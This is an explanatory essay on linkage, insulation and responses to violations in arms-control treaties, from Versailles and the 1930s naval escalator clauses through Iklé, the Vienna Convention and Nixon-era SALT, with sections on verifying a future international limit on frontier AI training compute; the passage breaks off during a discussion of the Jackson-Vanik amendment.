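# Linkage and responses to violations in arms control, and what they mean for agreements on frontier AI

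## What linkage means and what can follow a violation

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. New START, a separate treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, was working as agreed. Should the breach of the INF Treaty have affected New START?

Arms-control agreements raise this kind of question because a state gives up weapons, or the option of building them, in return for the same restraint from a rival, and no world authority automatically punishes whichever of them cheats. States therefore write separate procedures into each treaty, as Dunworth explains in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019), a legal survey of the agreements on weapons of mass destruction. If those procedures fail to settle a dispute, the injured parties have to choose their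 own response and decide how far beyond the original dispute it should extend.

Linkage means making one agreement or provision depend on conduct under another, or on conduct outside any agreement. Insulation, which diplomats often call compartmentalisation, means keeping an agreement running while the parties deal with a dispute or violation separately.

President Nixon described linkage in a 1969 letter to his defence secretary, which the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I* summarises. He wrote that the Soviets "cannot expect to reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension in another. His adviser Henry Kissinger said that under the same policy, progress on one issue would give momentum to the others, so linkage can work as a reward as well as a penalty.

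*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023) is a good modern statement of insulation. Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, praised the Cold War habit of limiting nuclear risks even when the two sides could agree on little else, and complained that China had not yet shown any willingness to do the same. He also offered Russia talks without preconditions, but said this did not mean without accountability. A state can practice insulation and still respond firmly to a violation, as long as its response leaves the agreement in place.

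### Inward, outward and internal linkage

Linkage can take three forms. Under inward linkage, states decide whether to sign, ratify or keep an agreement based on conduct outside it. For example, Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year into its war in Ukraine, and declared that there could be no "business as usual", as *The Role of U.S. Diplomacy in Countering Russia's Nuclear Threats and Misbehavior* (2023) recounts. Under outward linkage, states respond to a breach with measures outside the agreement, such as a trade embargo on a state that has built a forbidden weapon. Under internal linkage, they respond to a breach of one provision by suspending others in the same agreement. The United States did this on 1 June 2023, when it stopped sending Russia the day-to-day notifications that New START required. Russia had already stopped cooperating with the treaty's inspections but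 had promised to respect the caps on weapons, as AP's *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control* (2023) reported. Sullivan said that the United States would keep to the caps as long as Russia did.

These three labels are not standard terms. They are used here only to separate cases that writers on the subject often run together. The label also depends on which treaty one starts from. For example, cutting back New START because of the INF breach would have been outward linkage for the INF Treaty and inward linkage for New START. Even "linkage" and "compartmentalisation" are used inconsistently. *Analyzing the Prospects of Renewed U.S.-Russia Arms Control Engagement* describes the détente of the 1970s as a time of compartmentalisation, while the US State Department's historians treat linkage as one of the foundations of Nixon's policy in those same years. A government can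 do both, by tying the opening of talks to a war and then keeping the signed treaty out of later disputes.

### From a private question to the use of force

Dunworth describes the steps that treaties provide against a suspected violator as a "ladder" that starts with consultation and gradually becomes more severe. The table extends this idea to any response a state might make, inside or outside the treaty, and orders the responses by reach, meaning how much they affect beyond the disputed act.

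| Response | What the injured side does | What happens to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Raises its concern in closed talks and asks for an explanation | It runs as before |
| Extra inspection | Asks to see the suspected site or more data | It runs as before, with closer checking |
| Matching the violator's gain | Takes a permitted step that cancels the advantage | It stays in force |
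| Suspending a provision | Stops performing one duty, such as sending data | It stays in force in part |
| Suspending the treaty | Stops performing all its duties but leaves a way back | It lies dormant |
| Penalties elsewhere | Cuts trade, technology or cooperation under other treaties | It may survive, if the violator does not retaliate against it |
| Withdrawal | Leaves for good, usually after giving notice | It ends, if there were only two parties |
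| Force | Attacks the forbidden weapon or facility | Its future depends on what follows the attack |

Most disputes never get past consultation. Each of the US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties examined in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) set up a joint commission for consultation. Most questions brought to these commissions were technical, and were settled when one side explained an odd-looking activity or the two sides adjusted a procedure. Serious accusations usually start in private too, because a government can correct a violation more easily if it has not yet publicly denied it. American officials held senior-level talks with Russia for more than a year before publicly accusing it of a violation in 2014, according to *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (Rose, 2017), the congressional testimony of a former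 head of arms-control compliance at the State Department.

A response is usually called proportionate when it matches what the violator gains from the violation. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, proposed, for example, that Washington announce a plan to test radar-carrying airships in Eastern Europe, and go ahead if Russia had not corrected its conduct within about six months. If Russia then deployed the missile, the airships and extra air-defence interceptors could stay in the region permanently. Russia would gain little from the new missile, and the United States would not have broken any treaty.

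Suspending a provision is different, because the state stops doing something the treaty requires. Lawyers call this a countermeasure when an injured state does it to bring the violator back into compliance, keeps it proportionate and makes it as reversible as possible. Sullivan said the halt to notifications met all these conditions, and that Russia would receive the data again once it returned to full compliance.

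A response that reaches further is not always more severe. A token trade sanction reaches further than suspending inspections but may hurt far less. Responses near the bottom of the table do not always hurt the violator most, either. Acton thought that American withdrawal from the INF Treaty would do Moscow "a big favor", since Russia had complained about the treaty for a decade but did not want the diplomatic blame for leaving it. The more drastic the response, the more it needs proof that others will believe. Dunworth warns that even a lawful countermeasure may be politically difficult without independent or otherwise credible confirmation of the violation.

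### How states check one another

That proof has to come from verification, the monitoring, inspection and judgement by which parties decide whether others are complying. Verification normally begins with each party declaring what it has and where, and updating the figures as things move. Inspectors then visit some of the declared places and check what they find against the declaration. Some treaties also provide for challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a particular site. Parties can also use satellites, radar and other intelligence tools, known in the treaties as national technical means, to look for undeclared items without the other side's permission. None of these methods is worth much alone, because without inspections the other parties have to take a declaration on trust, and inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find a secret one.

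Judging compliance is the last step, and under the US-Russian treaties each government did this for itself. Podvig and Woolf stress that data can remain ambiguous after careful analysis, that treaty language can be vague, and that political considerations sometimes decide the finding. So a government may miss a real violation, or it may raise a false alarm by finding a violation when the other party was complying. Negotiators wanted to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it, but they never aimed for certainty. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, promised the Senate "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the INF Treaty would meet that standard of detection.

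Verification matters more when an agreement requires each side to give up something it badly wants. Where the parties give up little, a treaty can survive some uncertainty about compliance, because cheating brings little military benefit. Podvig and Woolf observe that some Cold War treaties were like this, and merely ratified forces that both sides would probably have chosen anyway. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare states that cannot check one another to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both held back, but a state that holds back alone does worse than if neither had, so neither dares to hold back without seeing what the other is doing. An agreement is verification-dependent if its parties can escape this dilemma only by checking compliance. If the checking stops, the parties lose their reason to accept the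 limits, even if the limits remain on paper.

### What an agreement on AI compute would limit

A limit on the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would probably be an agreement of this kind. Developers create such a system in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The computing power used to train or run AI systems is called compute. The total computation in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

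Suppose a data centre trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. This run would exceed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but not one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

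The same sum shows why negotiators are interested in chips. Even if those 10,000 chips never stood idle, they could do only about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, so an inspector who has counted them can rule out a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at that site within the year without reading any code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives further reasons for working through compute: large data centres are physical and hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. An algorithm has none of these properties. An engineer can memorise it or send it as a file while the original owner keeps it, and nobody can count the copies.

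An agreement could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips a country may operate outside inspection, or both. The Scientific Advisory Board outlines a modest version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a very large run, and the company that supplies the compute checks the notification before granting access.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, however. Satellites can show the building and its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods are of limited use for verifying rules about computations, and that the inspected state has to cooperate. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. The Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on devices built into chips to report what kind of work a chip has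 done. Expert estimates ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

The threshold can also become outdated. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites, so Harack and colleagues assume both in their planning. A developer might also use smuggled chips or rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement.

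### The argument for each side

Advocates of linkage argue that a state gains if it breaks one agreement and keeps every benefit of the others, and that other states will notice. Protest alone does not reduce that gain. If a violation also puts trade, technology or another treaty at risk, a state that knows in advance what it could lose may decide not to cheat. Linkage also offers a response stronger than a complaint but short of war, which matters when the injured side has no easy way to cancel the gain.

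A deeper version of the argument concerns the purpose of arms control. PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), a Russian reply to Sullivan, argues that arms control "does not exist in a vacuum" and is only a means of reducing the risk of war. If the main danger comes from elsewhere (for the PIR Center, from NATO's expansion towards Russia), a separate agreement on warheads gives the other side the part it wanted without reducing that danger. The article is openly partisan, but an American senator who refused to ratify a treaty with a state that had just invaded its neighbour could make the same argument.

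Defenders of insulation reply that linkage harms both parties, and often does more harm to the one that imposes it. Acton argued for leaving New START alone because of its inspections and data exchanges, which he called the most effective means the United States had of following Russia's nuclear modernisation. Russian analysts could learn a good deal about American forces from the newspapers, but American analysts had no such help from the Russian press, so Washington would have lost more information than Moscow if the exchanges had ended. He added that worsening relations made the treaty more valuable, because they made a Russian build-up more likely. Rose agreed in 2017, and pointed out that Russia was still complying with New START.

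The first year of the war in Ukraine gave this view some support. Inspections had been paused since the pandemic, but the two governments kept notifying each other about their missiles and launchers, sometimes several times a day. *The Role of U.S. Diplomacy in Countering Russia's Nuclear Threats and Misbehavior* says these notifications gave both sides significant confidence that Russia's nuclear threats were not the prelude to an attack.

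Putin then suspended the treaty, which shows that insulating arms control from other disputes works only if both sides agree to it. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, a dialogue on arms control is unlikely to survive outright hostility, and compartmentalisation may have worked only "in a very narrow sense". The PIR Center's refusal was blunter, and no American offer to keep the subjects apart could overcome it.

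Both camps can accept that arms control is a means to an end. From that premise, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2017) concluded that a state should keep or leave each agreement according to whether it makes the state safer, a conclusion quite unlike the PIR Center's. In practice, the camps disagree mostly about which side needs the threatened benefit more. The case for linkage is strong when the violator needs the benefit and the injured side does not, as with access to a market or to advanced chips. Giving up inspections is the hardest to justify, because the injured side needs them to find out whether the penalty has worked. But if the violator has already shut the inspectors out, insulating inspections from the dispute preserves much less.

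## Before 1969: escalator clauses, Iklé's question and the law of breach

Governments had to choose how to respond to violations well before nuclear weapons existed. The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany until January 1927 and found many violations, including hidden stocks of weapons. The German army also trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. In March 1935 Hitler stopped hiding the violations and announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription.

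Britain, France and Italy protested, and the Council of the League of Nations condemned the breach, but nobody imposed a penalty. In June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of the British one, far more than the Treaty of Versailles had permitted. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France again did little more than protest.

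The Allies knew about most of this, so better detection would not have helped much. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes Versailles among its four cases of noncompliance and asks whether the violator in each case had more at stake than the enforcers. Germany clearly did. Many people in Britain had come to think the treaty unfair, partly because the victors had spoken of disarming too but had not. France had used force once, occupying the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and the cost made it unwilling to act alone again. Voters were another obstacle. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, admitted in November 1936 that campaigning for rearmament a few years earlier would have lost him the election.

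The Allies had also given up their best means of pressure when they withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. The troops had been there to guarantee that Germany would carry out the treaty. Without them, the Allies had few options between protesting and invading.

### The naval escalator clauses

The naval treaties of the 1930s provided something in between. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so Britain risked being tied to a fixed fleet while its neighbours built more ships. The negotiators therefore added an escalator clause, which let a party exceed a limit by a notified amount if another state's shipbuilding made that necessary, while the treaty stayed in force.

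Three countries used the 1930 treaty's provisions in 1936, mostly to keep old ships they would otherwise have had to scrap, according to the Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage*. When Japan invoked the clause for its submarines, American officials replied that they did not question its right to be the sole judge of its security needs, according to the Office of the Historian.

By then Japan was leaving the treaty system. It had given notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and it walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it that March. The new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the caps on total tonnage and instead limited the size and guns of individual ships. It also required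 each party to send the others its building programme every year, and the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. For any other departure from the limits, the parties had to use one of two escalator clauses, Articles 25 and 26.

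| | Article 21 (1930) | Article 25 (1936) | Article 26 (1936) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A party believes that building by a state outside the limits materially affects its security | A state outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits | A party believes that some other change of circumstances materially affects its security |
| Notice | The party states the increase and its reasons, with no waiting period | The party states the exact departure and its reasons, then consults the others; three months must pass | As under Article 25 |
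| Permitted increase | The tonnage the party has notified | Whatever the party considers necessary for its security, after talks meant to keep it small | Changes to that year's building programme, but no larger ships or guns |
| Others' right to match | A proportionate increase in the same category | The same freedom to exceed the limits | The same freedom to change their programmes |

None of these clauses required the other parties' approval. Article 25 did require an actual ship, whereas under Article 21 a government needed only an opinion about its own security. Even a right to a "proportionate" increase could cause disagreement. The American navy secretary thought that if another country added light cruisers, the United States could add heavy ones, but one of his admirals disagreed.

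### The battleship limit in 1938

According to Time, Britain, France and the United States heard early in 1938 that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, and officially asked Japan whether this was true. Japan replied before the deadline but would not give the assurances the three governments wanted.

On 8 March Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, told his embassy in London that he saw serious objections to using Article 25, because there was no "completely convincing evidence" that a state outside the treaty had ordered an oversized ship (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). But he thought Japan's refusal to provide information in itself affected American security. Later that month Washington proposed wording that did not depend on such evidence. In a draft note published by the Office of the Historian, it stated that Japan's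 refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports.

France was reluctant. Its representative in London said that his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building such ships, and warned the others about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty, according to a document from the Office of the Historian. France's naval rivals were Germany and Italy, and a higher limit might encourage them to build larger ships too. Britain had also worried about this, and in 1937 had planned to warn Japan that using the escalator clause could "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to another document from the Office of the Historian.

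Britain and the United States gave notice anyway at the end of March. The Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to reply. The parties then consulted for three months and on 30 June signed the agreement listed in the Office of the Historian's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*. It raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The consultations made a difference, because Hull had asked in March for no upper limit. *NAVY STRENGTH*, a newspaper report from April, reported that France had already said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher.

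The clause let the United States design its 45,000-ton Iowa-class battleships without leaving the treaty. The parties still had to exchange their building plans, and the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines stayed in place. If its only choices had been to keep the old battleship limit or leave, the United States would probably have left, and the exchange of plans might have ended as well.

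But the clause could not stop Japan, which was not a party and so was breaking no promise. The others were only making sure that they could keep up. Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, before the others asked. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so even the new limit was far too low to match it.

The clause also depended on honest declarations, because nobody could invoke it against an excess they had not discovered. Germany had accepted the same size limits in a 1937 agreement with Britain, but declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when the true figure was over 41,000. Article 24 allowed any party at war to suspend its obligations, and in practice the limits lapsed soon after war began in September 1939.

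### Iklé's question: after detection, what?

After 1945 the debate over arms control turned to detection. Negotiators working on a nuclear test ban argued for years over instruments and inspections, because an underground test can look like an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this debate left out half of the problem. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from cheating. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

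Suppose a state gains 10 from cheating, whether or not anyone finds out, and loses 4 if the other side detects the cheating and reacts. If better inspections raise the chance of detection from a half to a certainty, the expected loss rises from 2 to 4, which is still less than the gain. The other side would do better to spend its effort on a stronger reaction than on more inspectors.

Iklé considered four consequences that a violator might fear. He expected little from world opinion, partly because the public soon forgets, and doubted that outrage would lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator.

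Iklé thought the political reaction of the injured country mattered more, but he was not confident about that either. Economic and political sanctions would work better against cautious violators than against adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured government might have other policies "which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion" (1961 article, quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). This is the usual objection to outward linkage, that it also hurts the state that imposes it.

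Another possible response was military restoration, meaning measures that bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. The American response in 1938 was roughly this, since it aimed to match Japan's ships. Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if it escapes detection and ends up about where it would have been anyway if it is caught. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". His argument is most convincing for a state that never valued the agreement much. A state that signed because it feared an arms race it could not afford would lose something if the race resumed.

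Iklé gave the most emphasis to the fourth consequence, measures that go beyond restoration. The injured state would treat the violation as proof of hostile intent, give up its negotiated restraint and build more than it would have built without the agreement. The violator would risk a lasting military disadvantage for a temporary gain. But Iklé called this response a "double sacrifice" for the injured state, because its citizens would have to pay more for defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

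He expected democracies to hesitate for that reason. The government would first need evidence that the public accepted as authoritative and impartial. Some voters would then oppose any military response for fear of nuclear war, and leaders would be reluctant to endanger their other plans. A violator could foresee this and might reasonably conclude that it could discourage a response or endure one. British policy before 1936 had followed much the same course.

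Roberts, an American defence analyst, returned to the question forty years later and found that governments had much better tools. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures since 1961, many with their own bodies for settling disputes, and the UN Security Council could act on serious cases. Sanctions had also become more useful. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said they had helped persuade its leaders to make a deal.

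Roberts also found new difficulties. Most later treaties had many parties, and states that did not feel threatened by a particular violation had little reason to help punish it. Middle Eastern countries, for example, took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq. Restoration was sometimes impossible, since the United States was not going to respond to Russia's violations of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding the arsenal it had given up in 1969. American evidence had also lost credibility with allies, especially after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. He concluded that the setting had changed fundamentally since 1961 but the problem had "changed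 hardly at all".

Some American officers have since put more faith in detection. In 2021 General David Berger, then head of the Marine Corps, proposed "deterrence by detection", in which the United States would expose an adversary's moves to the world. In a 2023 reply, reprinted in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Trachtenberg points out that Moscow kept its banned missile after Washington had exposed it, and invaded Ukraine after months of published warnings. These examples show that exposure fails against a government that has already made up its mind, but not how often it discourages an undecided one, because a violation that never happens leaves little evidence.

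Daley restated Iklé's point for AI in August 2026. He considered an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. If inspectors detect a prohibited run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, Daley writes, the agreement has provided "information, not a warning". He would therefore monitor runs while they are under way and have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Timing matters more for AI than it did for battleships, which took years to build and so gave a rival time to start building its own.

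### The right to withdraw

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States never settled their argument over inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. It allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if that party decided that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

Negotiators copied this clause for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds versions of it in several nuclear treaties and recommends including one, with four months' notice, in an agreement to limit AI training. A government can invoke the clause even if no one else has broken the treaty, and it decides for itself whether the conditions are met. The reference to the treaty's subject somewhat discourages inward linkage, since an invasion in another part of the world would be an awkward reason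 to leave a test ban. But no court routinely reviews the decision, and the clause provides no response milder than withdrawal.

### Breach and suspension under the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives states more options. Russia and China are parties to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

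Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret missile force would normally qualify under a treaty that limits missiles, but a single late report would not. In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one party entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

The rules are stricter when a treaty has more than two parties. Suppose five states agree to limit their missiles and one secretly builds more. If the other four all agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all five. If they don't all agree, a state that the breach specially affects, such as a neighbour within range of the new missiles, can suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator.

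That rule does not work well for arms control, because a country cannot limit its missiles towards three states and not towards a fourth. Article 60 therefore has a separate rule for treaties in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party. Any party except the violator can then suspend the treaty with respect to itself, without waiting for the others. The UN lawyers who drafted the article had disarmament treaties in mind. A multilateral limit on AI compute would probably fall under the same rule if each party held back only because the others did. One material breach could then allow every other party to suspend the agreement, although none would have to.

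A state must normally notify the other parties before it acts on a breach, and wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. While a treaty is suspended, the parties must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption. The treaty's own provisions on breach still apply, so negotiators can specify different responses in the text.

Under Article 44, a state generally cannot drop some provisions of a treaty and keep the rest. It can act against particular clauses alone only if they can be applied separately, were not an essential reason for the other parties to accept the treaty, and can be removed without making it unjust to continue the rest. Inspections in an agreement that depends on verification would probably fail the second test, since the parties accepted the limits because they could check them. But Article 44 makes an exception for Article 60, which permits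 suspension "in part". An injured state can therefore answer a material breach with internal linkage, for instance by suspending its data exchanges while still observing the limits on weapons.

The Convention gives much less support to linkage between treaties. In a 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a party may end a treaty for breach only if the other party has materially breached that same treaty. Violations of other agreements may justify countermeasures but not termination.

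### Countermeasures and lawful pressure

An injured state can also put pressure on the violator while continuing to observe the treaty. It can cancel a summit, stop voluntary aid, restrict exports that no agreement obliges it to allow, or deploy weapons that the treaty permits. These acts, which lawyers call retorsion, are unfriendly but lawful, so the state does not have to prove a violation first.

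Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a violation, because they are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but which courts and governments often rely on. An injured state must first call on the violator to comply, and must normally give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can act faster if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and they must end once the violator complies. They cannot include force or breaches of fundamental human rights.

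Unlike suspension under Article 60, countermeasures do not require a material breach and need not concern the same treaty. A state could answer a violation of an arms treaty by withholding a benefit it owes under a trade agreement, unless the trade agreement rules this out. The law therefore allows outward linkage between treaties, but only as temporary pressure. The United States relied on the rules on countermeasures in 2023 when it withheld New START data from Russia.

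A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If the alleged violation did not happen, the accuser is itself responsible for an unlawful act.

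## 1969 to 1980: arms talks tied to Soviet conduct elsewhere

When the United States first tied arms talks to Soviet conduct, the two countries had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, so neither could have broken one. In this case of inward linkage, the question was whether the United States should negotiate with the Soviet Union, and later whether it should ratify what they had negotiated, while the Soviet Union was arming one side in wars elsewhere.

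President Johnson had used linkage before Nixon did. In 1968 he and the Soviet government agreed to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the Soviets were ready to start in Geneva on 30 September. Johnson postponed them after Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. But Nixon, who took office in January 1969, thought Johnson had generally tried too hard to keep arms control separate from other disputes.

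### Holding back the talks

Nixon and Kissinger mainly wanted Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East, because the Soviet Union armed both North Vietnam and Israel's Arab enemies. On 2 January 1969 Kissinger met Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer working under cover at the embassy in Washington. He told Sedov that the new administration wanted more progress on both before it committed to arms talks, according to a record in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*. When Sedov asked whether a recent Soviet proposal on the Middle East would count as a sign of good faith, Kissinger said the administration would have to study it.

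Nixon wrote to his defence secretary on 4 February that the timing of the talks should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam. He also wanted to keep open, in public, the option of holding no talks. But he did not want "artificial linkages" between the details of separate negotiations, and he accepted that the two countries could probably keep cultural and scientific exchanges out of their disputes. The full text of the letter is in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*.

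Nixon's main worry was that the Soviets would use arms talks as a "safety valve". A government that invades its neighbour can expect some months of outrage, but the outrage does it less harm if other countries soon want to talk about disarmament. Nixon pointed out that disarmament talks had followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 within nine months. Kissinger gave the same reason in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. He wrote that whenever the Soviets made an aggressive move, people would argue that the new tension made arms control even more important. His objection was that an aggressor could count on this argument. Acton later made a similar case for arms control when arguing to keep New START.

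Kissinger did not think that politics always had to come first. In a press briefing on 6 February he said that in the 1950s Americans had expected political settlements to precede any arms agreement, and that a later school, to which he had belonged, had treated the arms race as a largely separate problem. Nixon wanted a position between the two, with enough political movement to show good faith. Kissinger also disagreed with conservatives who opposed SALT on principle. He thought nuclear weapons gave leaders a new kind of responsibility, and that limiting these weapons could free money for conventional forces.

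It remained unclear how much political movement Nixon required before arms talks could start. On 17 February he told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the two countries could agree on one issue before settling others, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. An American diplomat who attended thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. This vagueness let Nixon start the talks whenever he liked without appearing to back down, but Moscow could not tell what it had to do to get them.

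The delay had other causes besides linkage. A staff paper from January had recommended waiting so that the new administration could review the nuclear balance and reassure its European allies. Washington said in June that it was ready, but Moscow did not reply until October. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, with no settlement in sight in Vietnam or the Middle East.

The delay also hurt the United States. The Soviet Union was adding land-based missiles quickly while the American total stayed the same, so an earlier freeze would have favored Washington more. In May Dobrynin told an American envoy that the wait had increased distrust in Moscow. Some critics believe the two countries also missed their best chance to ban MIRVs, the multiple warheads that let one missile hit several targets, before either had deployed them. That is less certain, because Nixon and Kissinger rejected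 a MIRV ban when others proposed it.

### What Moscow gave in return

By mid-1972 Nixon had an agreement on Berlin, a first SALT agreement and a summit in Moscow. It is hard to say how much linkage contributed, because the Soviet leaders had been interested from the start. After reading a message that Dobrynin delivered in February 1969, Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets were prepared to move forward on a whole range of topics, including the Middle East, Vietnam and arms control. "In other words, we have the 'linkage,'" he wrote. "Our problem is how to play it."

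Berlin is the best example of linkage working. In the same message, the Soviet Union had said that respect for Europe's post-war order was of the first importance. West Germany accepted the post-war borders in a treaty it signed in Moscow in August 1970, but made clear that it would not ratify the treaty without a satisfactory agreement on Berlin. In September 1971 the Soviet Union joined the United States, Britain and France in an agreement that secured civilian access to West Berlin. West Germany had something that Moscow badly wanted, and it had asked for a specific concession that Moscow could accept.

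*Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret recordings to show that by 1971 he and Kissinger were often using other issues as leverage to get a SALT agreement. Kissinger thought Moscow's eagerness for a Berlin agreement gave him leverage over arms control, so he was prepared to delay the Berlin talks, even at the risk of bringing down the West German government. He also expected the American approach to China to make the Soviets more flexible.

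Linkage achieved much less in Vietnam. The Soviet Union kept supplying North Vietnam, which launched a large offensive in March 1972. Nixon responded in May by mining North Vietnam's harbours, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received him anyway, and they signed the SALT agreements on 26 May. In effect, the Soviet leaders kept arms control separate from an American attack on their own ally. Any restraint that SALT had produced in the Middle East was over by October 1973. During the Arab-Israeli war that month, the Soviet Union resupplied Egypt and Syria and threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces on alert.

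### The bargain inside SALT

"Linkage" also meant a trade within the talks themselves. The Soviet Union wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and in December 1970 formally proposed leaving offensive weapons until later. The United States had more ambitious ABM plans, and Nixon did not want to give up that advantage while Soviet missile numbers were still growing.

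On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement together with a freeze on new land-based missiles, according to Garrity and Mahan. Moscow eventually accepted the outline, and the two governments announced it on 20 May. A year later they signed an ABM treaty of unlimited duration and a five-year interim agreement that froze certain offensive forces.

This was an ordinary bargain over what an agreement should contain. Neither side had to change its conduct in Vietnam or Africa to get it, so an opponent of linkage could support it without contradiction. It was not internal linkage either, because neither side was responding to a breach. But American negotiators did warn that the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries failed to agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years.

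### Congress ties trade to emigration

Congress also linked trade with the Soviet Union to emigration, though this did not directly involve arms control. In August 1972 the Soviet Union introduced a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. That October the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as most other countries' goods. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded to the tax with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, but the president could waive the ban if he had assurances of freer emigration.

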